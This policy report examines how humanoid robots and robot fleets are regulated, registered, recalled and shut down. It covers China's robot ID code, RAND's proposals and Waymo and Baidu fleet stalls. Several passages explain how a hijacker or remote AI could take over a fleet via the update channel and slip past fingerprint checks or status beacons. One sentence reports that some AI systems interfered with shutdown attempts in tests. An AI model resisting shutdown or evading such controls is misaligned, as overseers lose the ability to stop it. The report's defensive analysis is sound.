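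Perlo and colleagues see a possible model in AV STEP, a proposed federal program for self-driving cars. Manufacturers in the program would have to disclose how they trained and tested their vehicles, where the vehicles are meant to drive and how people oversee them. No agency is the obvious one to run a similar program for humanoids, since the same robot might work in both factories and homes.

The strictest American measures are the July 2026 restrictions on imported robots. Vermeer and colleagues argued in 2025 that reliance on Chinese suppliers could let China conduct surveillance, sabotage and cyberattacks through robots already inside American buildings. Restricting imports makes sense if the main worry is a foreign government that can give orders to a manufacturer, but it doesn't address robots already in the country, or a hacker or AI system that takes over an American company's update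 channel.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

The United Kingdom still applies machinery regulations from 2008, based on the EU's older Directive. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have also had to state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. For self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the role of "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, which takes on legal responsibility in place of the driver. Perlo and colleagues consider this a useful precedent, but think it was easier to introduce for cars, which already had a large body of law, than it would be for care robots.

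South Korea has allowed certified mobile robots on pavements since 2023. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, transport and hiring, so a robot's duties depend heavily on where it works. Japan has also allowed small, slow delivery robots on pavements since 2023. Its 2025 AI law promotes development and carries no penalties. Japanese product liability law covers physical goods, including a robot with faulty built-in software, but it applies less clearly to a fault introduced by an update years after delivery.

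### Governance lag

Perlo and colleagues compared American, EU and British policy on ordinary robots, self-driving cars and AI agents that exist only as software. They found a serious lack of rules for all three technologies on five of the twelve risks they examined: job losses, inequality, concentration of power, emotional attachment to robots and large-scale social change.

Physical safety had more coverage, but they still identify three urgent problems. There is no good process for certifying robots that can go almost anywhere. There are few reliable tests of whether a robot resists manipulation or behaves in reality as it did in simulation. Rules for monitoring robots after sale are also vague. One contradiction they cite is less serious than they suggest. The Machinery Regulation requires certain safety records to be kept for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months, so a maker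 that keeps its records for a year satisfies both.

Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks the largest risk is that governments react too slowly. He divides this "governance lag" into three delays: seeing where companies use robots and what changes as a result, getting institutions to respond, and getting help to the people who lose out. His main concern is the effect on workers. If warehouse robots take over carrying while people keep packing, employment figures may stay the same even though the workers' hours and bargaining power have fallen.

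Liu proposes that large users report regularly on their robots, and that changes beyond set limits trigger a review. In his warehouse example, officials would step in if robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. He says these numbers are only illustrations. Such reports would also help with the lack of enforcement, because inspectors can't check robots that the authorities don't know about.

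Liu argues that existing rules cover individual machines and companies but not larger effects. He admits that the large-scale evidence concerns ordinary factory robots, such as the 295,045 that China installed in 2024, and that there is little data on robots with general AI models. His case for collecting data is therefore stronger than his case for calling delay the greatest risk.

### The case for relying on existing law

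Opponents of new rules can argue that most harms from humanoids will be familiar, such as burns, falls and crushed fingers. Product safety law already requires makers to prevent these, and liability law makes them pay when they fail. Even Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices could be a remedy if makers apply them.

They can add that early rules may lock in the wrong design. If Brooks is right, today's body shapes won't last. A detailed rule about legs would be useless if the successful machines had wheels, and could be harmful if makers had to keep legs to get approval. A rule that every emergency stop must cut power would be sensible for factory arms but dangerous for robots that need power to balance. Strict liability can also discourage useful products. Perlo and colleagues warn that makers may stay out of the market if they can't predict how courts will treat autonomous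 machines.

However, waiting can make robots harder to regulate. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hardest to change once people depend on it. Legislatures can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong design by stating the result they want. A rule such as "The robot must reach a safe state without injuring anyone nearby" would suit robots with either wheels or legs. But it would leave a different governance gap, a missing standard, until engineers agree how to test it.

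Liability works well for small accidents, such as kitchen fires, but poorly for catastrophes, because a maker can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a maker has assets of $500 million, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone hijacks its fleet and causes $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the maker's own expected loss is only $500,000. A safeguard that prevents the attack for $5 million a year would be worth it for society, but a maker that considered only its own losses would not buy it. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could cover the full amount. If the hijackers used the fleet to carry out a successful coup, the victims might also have no independent court in which to sue.

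There is therefore a good case for relying on existing law to deal with everyday injuries, provided authorities have the staff to enforce it. The case is much weaker for the hijacking of a whole fleet, because one failure could cause more damage than any maker could pay for.

### RAND's proposed bans

Vermeer and colleagues propose that governments consider banning some combinations of capabilities. They suggest carefully regulating mobile, dexterous robots that can run artificial general intelligence (AGI) on board, or banning them from some sensitive places. They would ban armed versions from all civilian settings, though armies might still have them. They would also consider banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk.

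They list several policies as examples rather than firm recommendations:

- Robots could run only narrow AI, built for navigation and particular tasks. An AGI could help to create that software but could not control the robot.
- An AGI could not write or download a robot's control software without a person's approval and supervision.
- Robots could receive wireless signals only from authorised sources.
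- Robots could install updates only while standing still at an authorised charging station and connected by cable.

The cable rule would stop an attacker from changing a robot's software while it works. It would give less protection against an attacker who controls the maker's own update channel, because the charging station might deliver a malicious update like any other. The wireless rule would let an authorised person steer a robot remotely, but it has a serious drawback: it could prevent a planning model in a data centre from directing a robot, as one does with Boston Dynamics' Spot. Without the wireless rule, limiting the robot's own computer achieves much less, since a remote AGI could control the robot without running on that computer.

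Hardware is easiest to verify. An inspector can see whether a robot has hands and can open it to identify its computer. It is much harder to decide whether software counts as AGI, because experts disagree about where the line is and have no agreed test. Researchers have already used a general-purpose language model to choose a humanoid's movements, and a ban written today would need to state whether it covers such experiments.

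Large fleets add a sampling problem. If a fraction $f$ of a fleet breaks the rules and an inspector checks $n$ robots at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is approximately

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of 14,000 robots carry a forbidden computer, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding one. If only 14 robots carry it, the inspector has to check about 3,000 for roughly the same chance. An attack on one building might need no more than 14 robots. Inspectors could check software more easily by having every robot report its version over the network, but a hijacked robot could report a false version.

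A remote update can also make any inspection out of date. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that governments would need permanent institutions to manage these risks, and they point to the agencies that oversee American aviation. Those agencies have an advantage because aircraft are expensive, relatively few and usually at an airport, whereas robot inspectors would first have to locate the robots.

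## Identity codes and registers for tracking robots

An identity code is a number that stays with one robot from factory to scrapping. People can use it to identify the robot, but not to locate it or monitor what it is doing. For example, a police officer who found a humanoid lying in a park could look up its code and learn who made it, but could not find a missing robot from its code alone.

People can locate a robot only by seeing it or receiving a signal from it, and they need its logs or live data to know what it is doing. Even a robot's identity code and position together can be misleading, because every robot in a hijacked fleet might keep its code and stay in its usual building until the attack began.

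A register links each robot's identity code to its maker, owner, use and status. China has started to build one, and The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* finds no equivalent in the United States or Europe. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to mark each machine with its model and any serial number, but no central database records who has each machine.

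### China's 29-character code

On 22 May 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry launched a platform for managing humanoids from production to scrapping, along with a standard that describes how to use it. Each robot gets a code of 29 characters. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the layout:

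| Position | Length | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 characters | Country |
| 3–6 | 4 characters | Maker |
| 7–12 | 6 characters | Model |
| 13–29 | 17 characters | The individual robot |

The serial number alone is as long as a car's full vehicle identification number. This layout has no room for operating data, although The Next Web suggests that such data is why the code is longer than a Chinese citizen's 18-character ID number. Anything that changes during a robot's life has to be stored on the platform, filed under the robot's code.

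周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, describes what the standard asks for at each stage:

1. The maker gives the robot a unique code that nobody can change, and controls quality throughout production.
2. Every humanoid sold or used in China gets an entry in the product information system.
3. If a key part needs replacing, the repairer must have authorisation, bind the code to the robot again and retest the robot.
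4. Before recycling, someone erases the robot's data and removes its links to accounts and other systems.

Binding an unchangeable code again presumably means keeping the same number and linking it to the new part in the platform's record. The care home's robot, which had every part replaced over six years, would therefore keep its code if authorised repairers did the work, and the code would not apply to a second robot built from the discarded parts.

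The platform also collects data on a robot's condition, including joint wear, battery decline and loss of precision. According to Ticong's *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* (2026), live operating data could reveal a worn part before it fails, and a later owner could check a robot's service history instead of testing it from scratch. This works across makers only if their robots report faults in the same way. 上海市人工智能行业协会's *团体标准《人形机器人状态监控信息分类与编码》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025) explains a draft Shanghai standard that sorts condition data by robot part, source of the reading and urgency. AgiBot and Fourier helped write the standard.

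At launch, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. A code shows only that a robot exists or once existed. The robot may be broken, or it may be in a storeroom or laboratory. The number of codes therefore does not by itself confirm that there are tens of thousands of humanoids "in operation", the figure Trock (2026) gives in *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots*.

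The number is more useful as a measure of the platform's coverage. Chinese makers shipped roughly 29,000 to 46,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to the launch, based on the competing shipment counts and assuming an even pace through the first half of 2026. The codes therefore covered about 60% to nearly all of them.

### Whether makers have to use the code

Reports conflict on whether identity codes are mandatory for humanoid robots in China. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a "no code, no market access" rule, and Beijing Daily writes that the standard mandates codes for all humanoids. However, Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that only group standards exist so far, while work on mandatory national standards continues. Chinese industry bodies issue group standards, which bind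 only the companies that choose to adopt them, even when the standards contain the word "must".

Guangming Daily's account fits later events better. In August, the ministry was still proposing to standardise identifiers and coding rules, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In October, China published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) calls them "recommended" standards and lists subjects such as perception and motion control, but not identity codes. As of December 2026, the code does not seem to be compulsory under national law.

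Makers may still find the identity-code system hard to avoid. More than 30 leading companies and several cities, including Beijing and Wuhan, have signed agreements to use it, and a city could refuse to buy robots without codes. According to 周, Unitree has connected all its machines to the platform. The largest makers also helped shape the system. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names Unitree's Wang Xingxing and AgiBot's Peng Zhihui among the committee's deputy chairs. Their involvement probably makes the rules easier to follow, but it also gives the companies that most need supervision a say in how strict that supervision is.

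On 2 December 2026, MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), and invited comments from 3 to 9 December. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that one of the nine, on ethical design, would require every robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter. Robots would also have to signal continuously that they are robots, though this signal would not identify the individual robot. The other eight cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, recording systems and the management of the machines, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026).

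N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* reports that the ministry asked only whether drafting should begin. Each standard then has an 18-month drafting period, so the texts might be ready around the middle of 2028. If China builds 100,000 humanoids in 2026, as the ministry expects, and output doubles every year, it will have built about half a million between the start of 2026 and that date. The drafters will have to decide whether the rule covers these existing robots. Adding an old robot to a database is easy, but fitting it with a tamper-proof identifier may mean opening it up.

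### Cars, drones and beacons

Car registration works well partly because number plates can be read from a distance. Roadside surveys by Britain's Department for Transport have usually found that fewer than 2% of vehicles in traffic are untaxed. Paying tax is different from registering, but the figure suggests that most drivers comply when cameras can check any passing car. Registration is also linked to insurance and safety recalls, so a driver who avoids it runs into trouble with those. A humanoid that never leaves a flat passes no cameras, and its owner may have no reason to report passing it on to a relative.

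Drones are a closer comparison, since they are also cheap and can be bought by post. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register recreational drones that weigh more than 250 grams. A hobbyist can put the same registration number on every drone they own, so the number identifies the owner but not necessarily the individual drone.

The FAA therefore added Remote ID, a rule that requires most registered drones to broadcast a radio signal in flight. The signal contains an identifier, the drone's position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive it, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. Enforcement began in March 2024. That year, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that police forces knew little about Remote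 ID and that the FAA had limited resources to help them use it.

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND have raised the idea of a status beacon, a signal that reports a robot's state without anyone having to scan it. It could go further than Remote ID by transmitting whether the robot is working, which software version it runs and whether a person is steering it.

| System | Identifies the machine | Locates it | Shows what it is doing |
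|---|---|---|---|
| Car number plate | Yes | Only where a person or camera sees it | No |
| US registration of hobby drones | Often only the owner | No | No |
| Remote ID | Yes | Within radio range | Only how it is moving |
| China's robot code | Yes, if someone can scan or read it | No | Only through data sent to the platform |
| Status beacon | If it includes the code | If it includes a position | Partly |

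Hijackers could falsify a beacon that ran on the robot's main computer. The maker could put the beacon on a separate chip, but that chip could report only what it measured itself, such as the robot's position or how much power its motors were drawing.

The authorities could instead treat silence as a warning. Suppose 14,000 robots are required to transmit, and each stops once a month because of a flat battery or a bad connection. That makes about 470 false alarms a day, and 14 hijacked robots that went silent would be hard to notice among them. Silence is more informative if many robots in one place, or many with the same software, stop transmitting at once.

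### Earlier proposals for robots and AI agents

In February 2017, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide register of "advanced robots", limited to categories where registration was necessary. It asked the European Commission to decide which categories those were and whether a new EU agency should run the register. The Parliament's main concern was compensation. It suggested that a compensation fund might cover a robot, and that anyone dealing with the robot could use its registration number to look up the fund and the limits of the fund's liability.

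Other parts of the plan were more eye-catching. New Atlas' *EU to debate robot legal rights, mandatory "kill switches"* describes a draft that opened with a reference to Frankenstein, recommended kill switches and compulsory insurance, and raised the question of whether robots might need a legal status as "electronic persons". The article doesn't mention the register, which the Commission never set up. In 2017 there were hardly any advanced robots to put in it, so the idea may have been too early.

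More recently, the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for AI agents. An agent would present its identifier to the people and services it dealt with, so they could tell it was an AI, learn who was responsible for it and report any harm it did. Such identifiers would have helped on RentAHuman, where nobody can be sure which job offers come from AI agents.

An agent's identifier and a robot's code have different lifespans. A robot's body lasts for years, whereas a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute and delete them an hour later. Under delegated control, investigators would need both, because the robot's code would identify only the machine that carried out the commands, and the agent's identifier would not show which of several robots the agent had moved. The robot's log is the natural place to link the two, since it could record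 the agent's identifier next to each command.

### What a register would need to record

China's code identifies a robot's maker and model but not its purpose or how much longer it will be safe to use. A register would need more fields to record those, as in the entries below for an invented hospital robot.

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Same since the factory | Maker |
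| Operator | A cleaning contractor | Operator |
| Intended purpose | Carrying loads indoors | Maker |
| Declared use | Moving linen on the ground floor | Operator |
| Software version | 5.3, installed 4 March | Robot or maker, at each update |
| Controller of updates | The maker | Maker, or whoever buys its assets |
| Remote AI model | The hospital's planning model | Operator |
| End of support | 30 June 2031 | Maker |
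| Permitted until | End of the lease, 1 May 2029 | Owner or licensing authority |
| Status | Working | Owner, operator or recycler |

These fields cover two of the five senses of purpose, the maker's intention and the operator's use. The model number gives some idea of what the robot can do. The assigned task changes too often for a register and belongs in the log, and nobody can fill in a field for the learned objective. Of the four clocks, the register can record the support period and the permitted period. There is no reliable date to enter for the end of the servers or the end of the body, because a company rarely knows when it will fail and the body's lifespan depends on wear.

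The register field that records who controls a robot's updates is the most useful one for assessing the danger from fleets. A regulator could use it to count the robots that one company can change, including those sold under other brands. If a company bought a failed maker's assets, the new owner's total would rise immediately, and the regulator could look into the sale.

The other fields are only as accurate as the reports they are based on. If one robot in ten changes hands each year and half of the buyers don't report the change, about 14% of entries will name the wrong operator after three years ($1-0.95^3 \approx 0.14$). Makers could prevent some of these errors by asking for the operator's details before an update installs, but this would give owners who value their privacy a reason to refuse updates, including security fixes.

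### One accident traced through the record

Suppose the hospital robot steps backwards on a staircase and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a hip. A guard reads the code on the robot's back, and the register lists the cleaning contractor as its operator. Without the register, the visitor's lawyer would probably have started with the hospital.

The declared use is moving linen on the ground floor, so the robot should not have been on the stairs. This suggests the contractor was at fault. But the software entry shows that version 5.3 arrived nine days before the accident, and the maker's notes for 5.3 mention improved climbing. The contractor may not have known that the robot could now use stairs.

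The repair record adds another possibility. An authorised repairer replaced an ankle joint in February, and the robot passed its retest, but the retest was on a flat floor.

The register has no further information to help investigators, so they check the robot's log. It shows that the hospital's planning model sent a request for clean linen on the second floor while the lift was out of order, and that the robot selected the stairs itself. The ankle moved normally throughout, but the robot's software had classed the visitor as part of the wall. The fault is therefore probably in version 5.3 of the software, although the contractor might share the blame for letting the planning model give the robot orders.

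Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind China's scheme, wants such records for the same reason. In 周's report, he argues that it is hard to tell user error from a product defect after an accident without trustworthy data recorded in real time. Liu Chuanhou of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center told China Daily that investigators could use a robot's code to find its operating logs and maintenance records.

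Once investigators suspect the software, they search the register for every robot running version 5.3 and find 3,100, with 240 operators. The maker can disable stair climbing in all of them that evening and warn the operators directly. A recall notice on a website might not reach a contractor who bought the robot second-hand.

### Robots that a register would miss

The hospital case is easy because everyone involved is honest and the robot came from a known factory. A home-built robot, such as a K-Bot assembled from K-Scale Labs' open designs, has no manufacturer to give it a code. A register could issue numbers to hobbyists, much as the FAA lets people add a small broadcasting device to a home-made drone. Most hobbyists would probably cooperate, but someone building a robot for an attack would not. This gap matters less for large fleets, since home builders can't produce thousands of humanoids.

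The definition of a humanoid creates a bigger gap. According to Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*, China's scheme covers humanoids that walk on two legs. If this is accurate, a maker could avoid the scheme by putting the same arms and computer on a wheeled base. The wheeled version would be just as capable in a hospital or warehouse with flat floors.

An exported robot keeps its code. A German inspector could tell from the code that the robot came from China, but would need access to the Chinese platform to learn more. Yu Xiuming, the deputy head of a Chinese standards institute that helped to draft the scheme, hopes that countries will eventually recognise each other's codes, according to Global Times. This looks unlikely in the United States, which already restricts Chinese robots because of concerns about who controls them. It would be simpler for two countries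 to keep separate registers and notify each other when a robot moves between them. Without such notices, the Chinese register might still list a robot as working in Wuhan after it had moved to Hamburg.

A stolen robot can be marked as "stolen" in the register, and the maker's servers can then block it. This would not affect a thief who keeps the robot offline, but a repair shop might notice the status if the law required it to look up the code. The same status would be useful in a hijacking, provided that the hijackers could not edit the register and mark their robots as scrapped. The authority would need a separate copy of the register that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to rewrite old ones.

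A code is easy to forge if it is only a printed label. Someone could photograph the label on a legitimate robot and stick a copy on another one. Records in the register might reveal the copy if both robots were scanned in different cities on the same day.

Authentication protects against forgery better than a label alone. The maker builds a chip holding a secret key into the robot and records the matching public key in the register. An inspector's device sends the robot a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the device checks the signature against the public key. A copied label fails this test. The test proves only that the right chip is present, so a forger could pass it by moving the chip to a different body, unless removing the chip destroyed it. *Identity and identification specification for hybrid robot applications* (2025), a draft standard from Chongqing's robotics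 society (重庆市机器人学会), covers both identity marks and authentication.

New software under an old code is the most serious case, because an update can replace the robot's AI model while the code stays genuine. Recording the version number helps if the maker is honest. For other makers, the register would need a fingerprint of the software, which is a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of the file does. A separate chip could calculate the fingerprint each time the robot started, sign it and send it to the register.

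Comparing the fingerprint of the model on a robot with the registered one would expose a hijacker who had replaced the model. A hijacker who controlled the maker's update channel could avoid detection by registering the malicious version as an ordinary update, because the fingerprints would then match. The check would also miss any change to a remote model that directs the robot.

### Privacy and state surveillance

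A register of humanoids also holds information about the people who use them. An entry for a patient-lifting robot at a private address reveals that somebody there probably can't get out of bed alone. Live data would show when the household sleeps and when the house is empty. The Next Web connects China's scheme to a wider preference for "state visibility" into how people use technology. Yu told Global Times that the standard would allow "full-territory control" of humanoids, and Guangming Daily reports plans for standards on electronic geofencing, which restricts where a machine can go. With geofencing, a system for identifying robots could also locate them.

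Like expiring permits, a register could help a government act against its opponents, since it would show which of them had robots and where to seize them. But the public would want to know if one company or ministry was quietly amassing 50,000 robots. Both uses depend on the same data, so the register's design has to separate access to totals from access to individual records.

The Remote ID rule for drones is a partial precedent. In 2022, an American appeals court rejected a racing-drone seller's claim that the rule allowed unconstitutional tracking. But drones fly in the open, where others can already see them. Courts generally protect the inside of a home more strongly, so the legal case for tracking would be much weaker for a robot in someone's bedroom.

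One way to limit access would be to give each group only what it needs:

- Anyone could look up a code and see the maker, the model, and whether the robot is stolen or under recall.
- Owners and operators could see everything about their own robots, including who else had looked.
- Safety inspectors could search by software version and contact the operators.
- Police would need a court order for a private owner's name or a robot's logs, except in an emergency that a judge reviewed afterwards.
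- The public would get regular totals of how many robots each company operates and how many each can update.

Software versions and support dates should probably stay off the public page. Otherwise an attacker could search for robots that no longer receive security fixes, which are the easiest to hijack.

The register could also hold less information. Investigators needed a log to trace the hospital accident, but the log could stay on the robot or with a separate company until they asked for it. A central database of every household robot's live position would add little to accident investigations and would greatly help burglars and secret police. For home robots, the register may only need the town, the type of use and a way for the authority to message the owner. Warehouses and hospitals, where most large fleets will probably be, have a weaker claim to secrecy.

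Access rules protect people only if courts can enforce them against the government that runs the register. Where courts can't do this, the government can access everything in the register, and the only dependable protection is to leave the most sensitive data out.

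## How a robot fleet could be stopped and scrapped

Decommissioning a robot means taking it out of use so that nobody can restart it, with its data erased and its parts accounted for. Marking it as "scrapped" in a register doesn't stop it from working. Decommissioning has six steps, and several people would have to carry them out.

| Step | Who would do it | What would prove it | If the software or its controller is hostile |
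|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the robot safely | Operator on site, or maker remotely | Somebody sees it parked with its motors off | It can ignore the order |
| 2. Withdraw its authority to run | Maker and register authority | Servers refuse its requests | It may no longer need permission |
| 3. Recover it | Owner, operator or technicians | A depot authenticates its identity chip | It may move away or hurt someone |
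| 4. Erase its data | Technician or recycler | A test finds nothing readable | It can falsely report an erasure |
| 5. Dismantle or destroy the parts that matter | Authorised recycler | An inspector matches the remains to serial numbers | This still works once people have the robot |
| 6. Record the result | Recycler and register authority | A signed entry that nobody can rewrite, plus spot checks | Hijackers may submit false entries |

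The parts that matter depend on the danger. The storage holds private recordings and the AI model, and the identity chip holds a secret key that a forger could use in another body. If the danger is that an AI system could use the body itself, the joints and hands matter too, because somebody could fit a new computer to an otherwise intact robot.

In an ordinary retirement, such as when a care home replaces a worn-out robot, the six steps can take weeks. The robot cooperates, and the main risk is that somebody skips a step to save money. A recall of a faulty model is more urgent but usually needs fewer steps. The maker restricts or stops the robots, corrects the software and returns them to work. It recovers and scraps only those it can't repair.

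In an emergency with hostile software, any step that relies on the robot's cooperation can fail. Some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, at least in artificial settings. Technicians should also change the usual order and disconnect the battery first. They should keep the storage for investigators, because erasing it would destroy the evidence of how the attack happened.

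### Recalls by remote update

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on the first two steps, because one company can change thousands of them at once. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has recalled its whole driverless fleet several times without asking anyone to bring in a car.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes a fault introduced by a software update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. The first case Waymo knew of was on 22 September 2025. It began sending out a correction 44 days later and reached all 3,067 vehicles in another 12 days. Waymo decided to call this a recall only on 2 December,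 after every car had received the correction.

Waymo can restrict its cars much faster than it can fix them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed down for flooded roads but did not always stop. On the day an empty car drove into floodwater, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from similar roads. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report 16 days later.

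NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that entered construction zones on freeways. Waymo took its fleet off freeways, allowed it back after making changes, and took it off again when seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on one day in May.

| Fault | Vehicles | When the remedy reached them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 5–17 November 2025 | Regulator is investigating whether it worked |
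| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026, as a driving restriction | Permanent correction still pending in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 16–29 June 2026 | California banned the cars from freeways in November |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final remedy by late November 2026 | Waymo stopped using freeways across the US |

The November figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

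A software update can reach every vehicle without fixing the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the school-bus violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. A regulator that counted only completed installations would have judged the recall fully successful. Proof that a humanoid robot has been corrected should therefore include its behaviour after the update as well as its software version.

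Waymo also owns all the affected cars, so it doesn't have to notify owners or persuade them to accept anything. Most robot makers will lack this advantage. A maker that had sold one humanoid to each of 3,000 families would have to deal with people who had switched off the Wi-Fi, moved house or given the robot away.

### When whole fleets stop in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that they occasionally request confirmation from remote staff before they continue. The cars got through 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

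The same thing could happen to robots that seem to need very little help. One operator can look after 30 robots if each rescue takes two minutes and the robots fail at different times. If a power cut makes all 30 need help at once, the last one waits 58 minutes.

San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure almost certainly counts stoppages rather than cars. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's fleet in the whole Bay Area at just over 800 cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which means many cars must have stopped more than once.

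People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March, Waymo would not tell the city how many remote operators it had for each car. Officials would need that number to judge whether this could happen again.

The city also had no direct way to stop the fleet. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising a *Fast Company* review of public records, reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. The mayor could not get through at first either, and the company suspended its service only after he wrote to one of its chief executives. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi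 Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Nobody was hurt, but the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because cars were passing on both sides. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology site, attributes the stoppage to a failure in Baidu's cloud system. It reports that the system repeatedly cut off one passenger's emergency calls, and that customer service answered only after he had called more than 20 times.

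China suspended new robotaxi permits in April and resumed them after an industry-wide review. Baidu's cars were taking passengers again in parts of Wuhan by August. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) notes that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause. Other companies therefore can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

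In a smaller stoppage, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

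Nobody had attacked any of these fleets, and the companies were trying to get the cars moving. A hostile controller could deliberately cause the same kind of blockage and choose which streets to block.

### RAND's order of safe shutdown

Stopping where it stands is a reasonable default for one confused robot. Vermeer and colleagues suggest it for a malfunctioning robot that has wandered into a crowded square, which could simply wait until the way is clear. But a drone can't stop in mid-air, so they propose an order of priorities for robots that malfunction:

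1. Avoid people.
2. Avoid critical infrastructure.
3. Move to a safe area and wait there for repair.

A legged humanoid is in some ways closer to the drone, because it needs power to stay upright. If it malfunctions while carrying a hot pan past a child, it should move away from the child before looking for somewhere to put the pan down. In a hospital, it should keep clear of the oxygen supply, even if that is where the nearest free floor is. It should go to a designated corner and sit only after it has dealt with such hazards.

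The order doesn't settle every case, such as a robot carrying a patient up a staircase. It also has to apply to the fleet as a whole. One robot may be able to sit safely in a corridor, but forty would keep beds from getting through. The RAND team suggests that radio transmitters could signal which places robots should avoid, and perhaps where they can go to shut down. A hospital could use them to keep a fire exit clear without knowing who made each robot.

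A hijacked robot would ignore these priorities if they were only part of its main software. This is one reason for RAND's second proposal, an encrypted wireless channel that only authorised human controllers can use. They could steer a robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. Vermeer and colleagues intend the channel for both hijacked and faulty robots.

For that to work, the channel has to bypass the software that the hijackers have replaced. A maker could connect it to a separate chip that controls the motors' power supply. To stop a standing robot without making it fall, the chip would need its own simple program for crouching or sitting. This may be feasible, since Figure's balance controller is already a small network. However, sitting down safely while carrying something is harder than keeping balance in a maker's own demonstrations.

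RAND's third proposal, that robots install updates only by cable at an authorised charging station, would also ensure that they get regular updates and urgent security fixes. A busy humanoid needs charging several times a day, so the rule would delay most fixes by only a few hours.

The delay matters more for a restriction like the one Waymo imposed after the flood. The wireless channel could carry a simple order to stop, while changes to the robot's abilities would have to wait for the cable. A hijacker who took over the wireless channel could then halt the robots but not give them new software.

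### A channel that can stop every robot

An attacker who captured a channel for stopping every robot could use it at the worst moment. If robots delivered medicine, cooked and moved patients in every hospital in a city, a criminal could halt them and demand payment to restart them. Vermeer and colleagues list disabled driverless cars among the ways an attacker could create traffic jams. If the channel also lets operators steer the robots to regain control of the fleet, as RAND's does, capturing it would be far more dangerous, because the attacker could steer them too.

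A fleet without a stop channel is still at risk, because an attacker who takes over the update channel can stop the robots or do something worse, and the people in charge would have no separate way to respond. The design problem is to make the stop channel as hard to misuse as possible while ensuring it still works when people need it.

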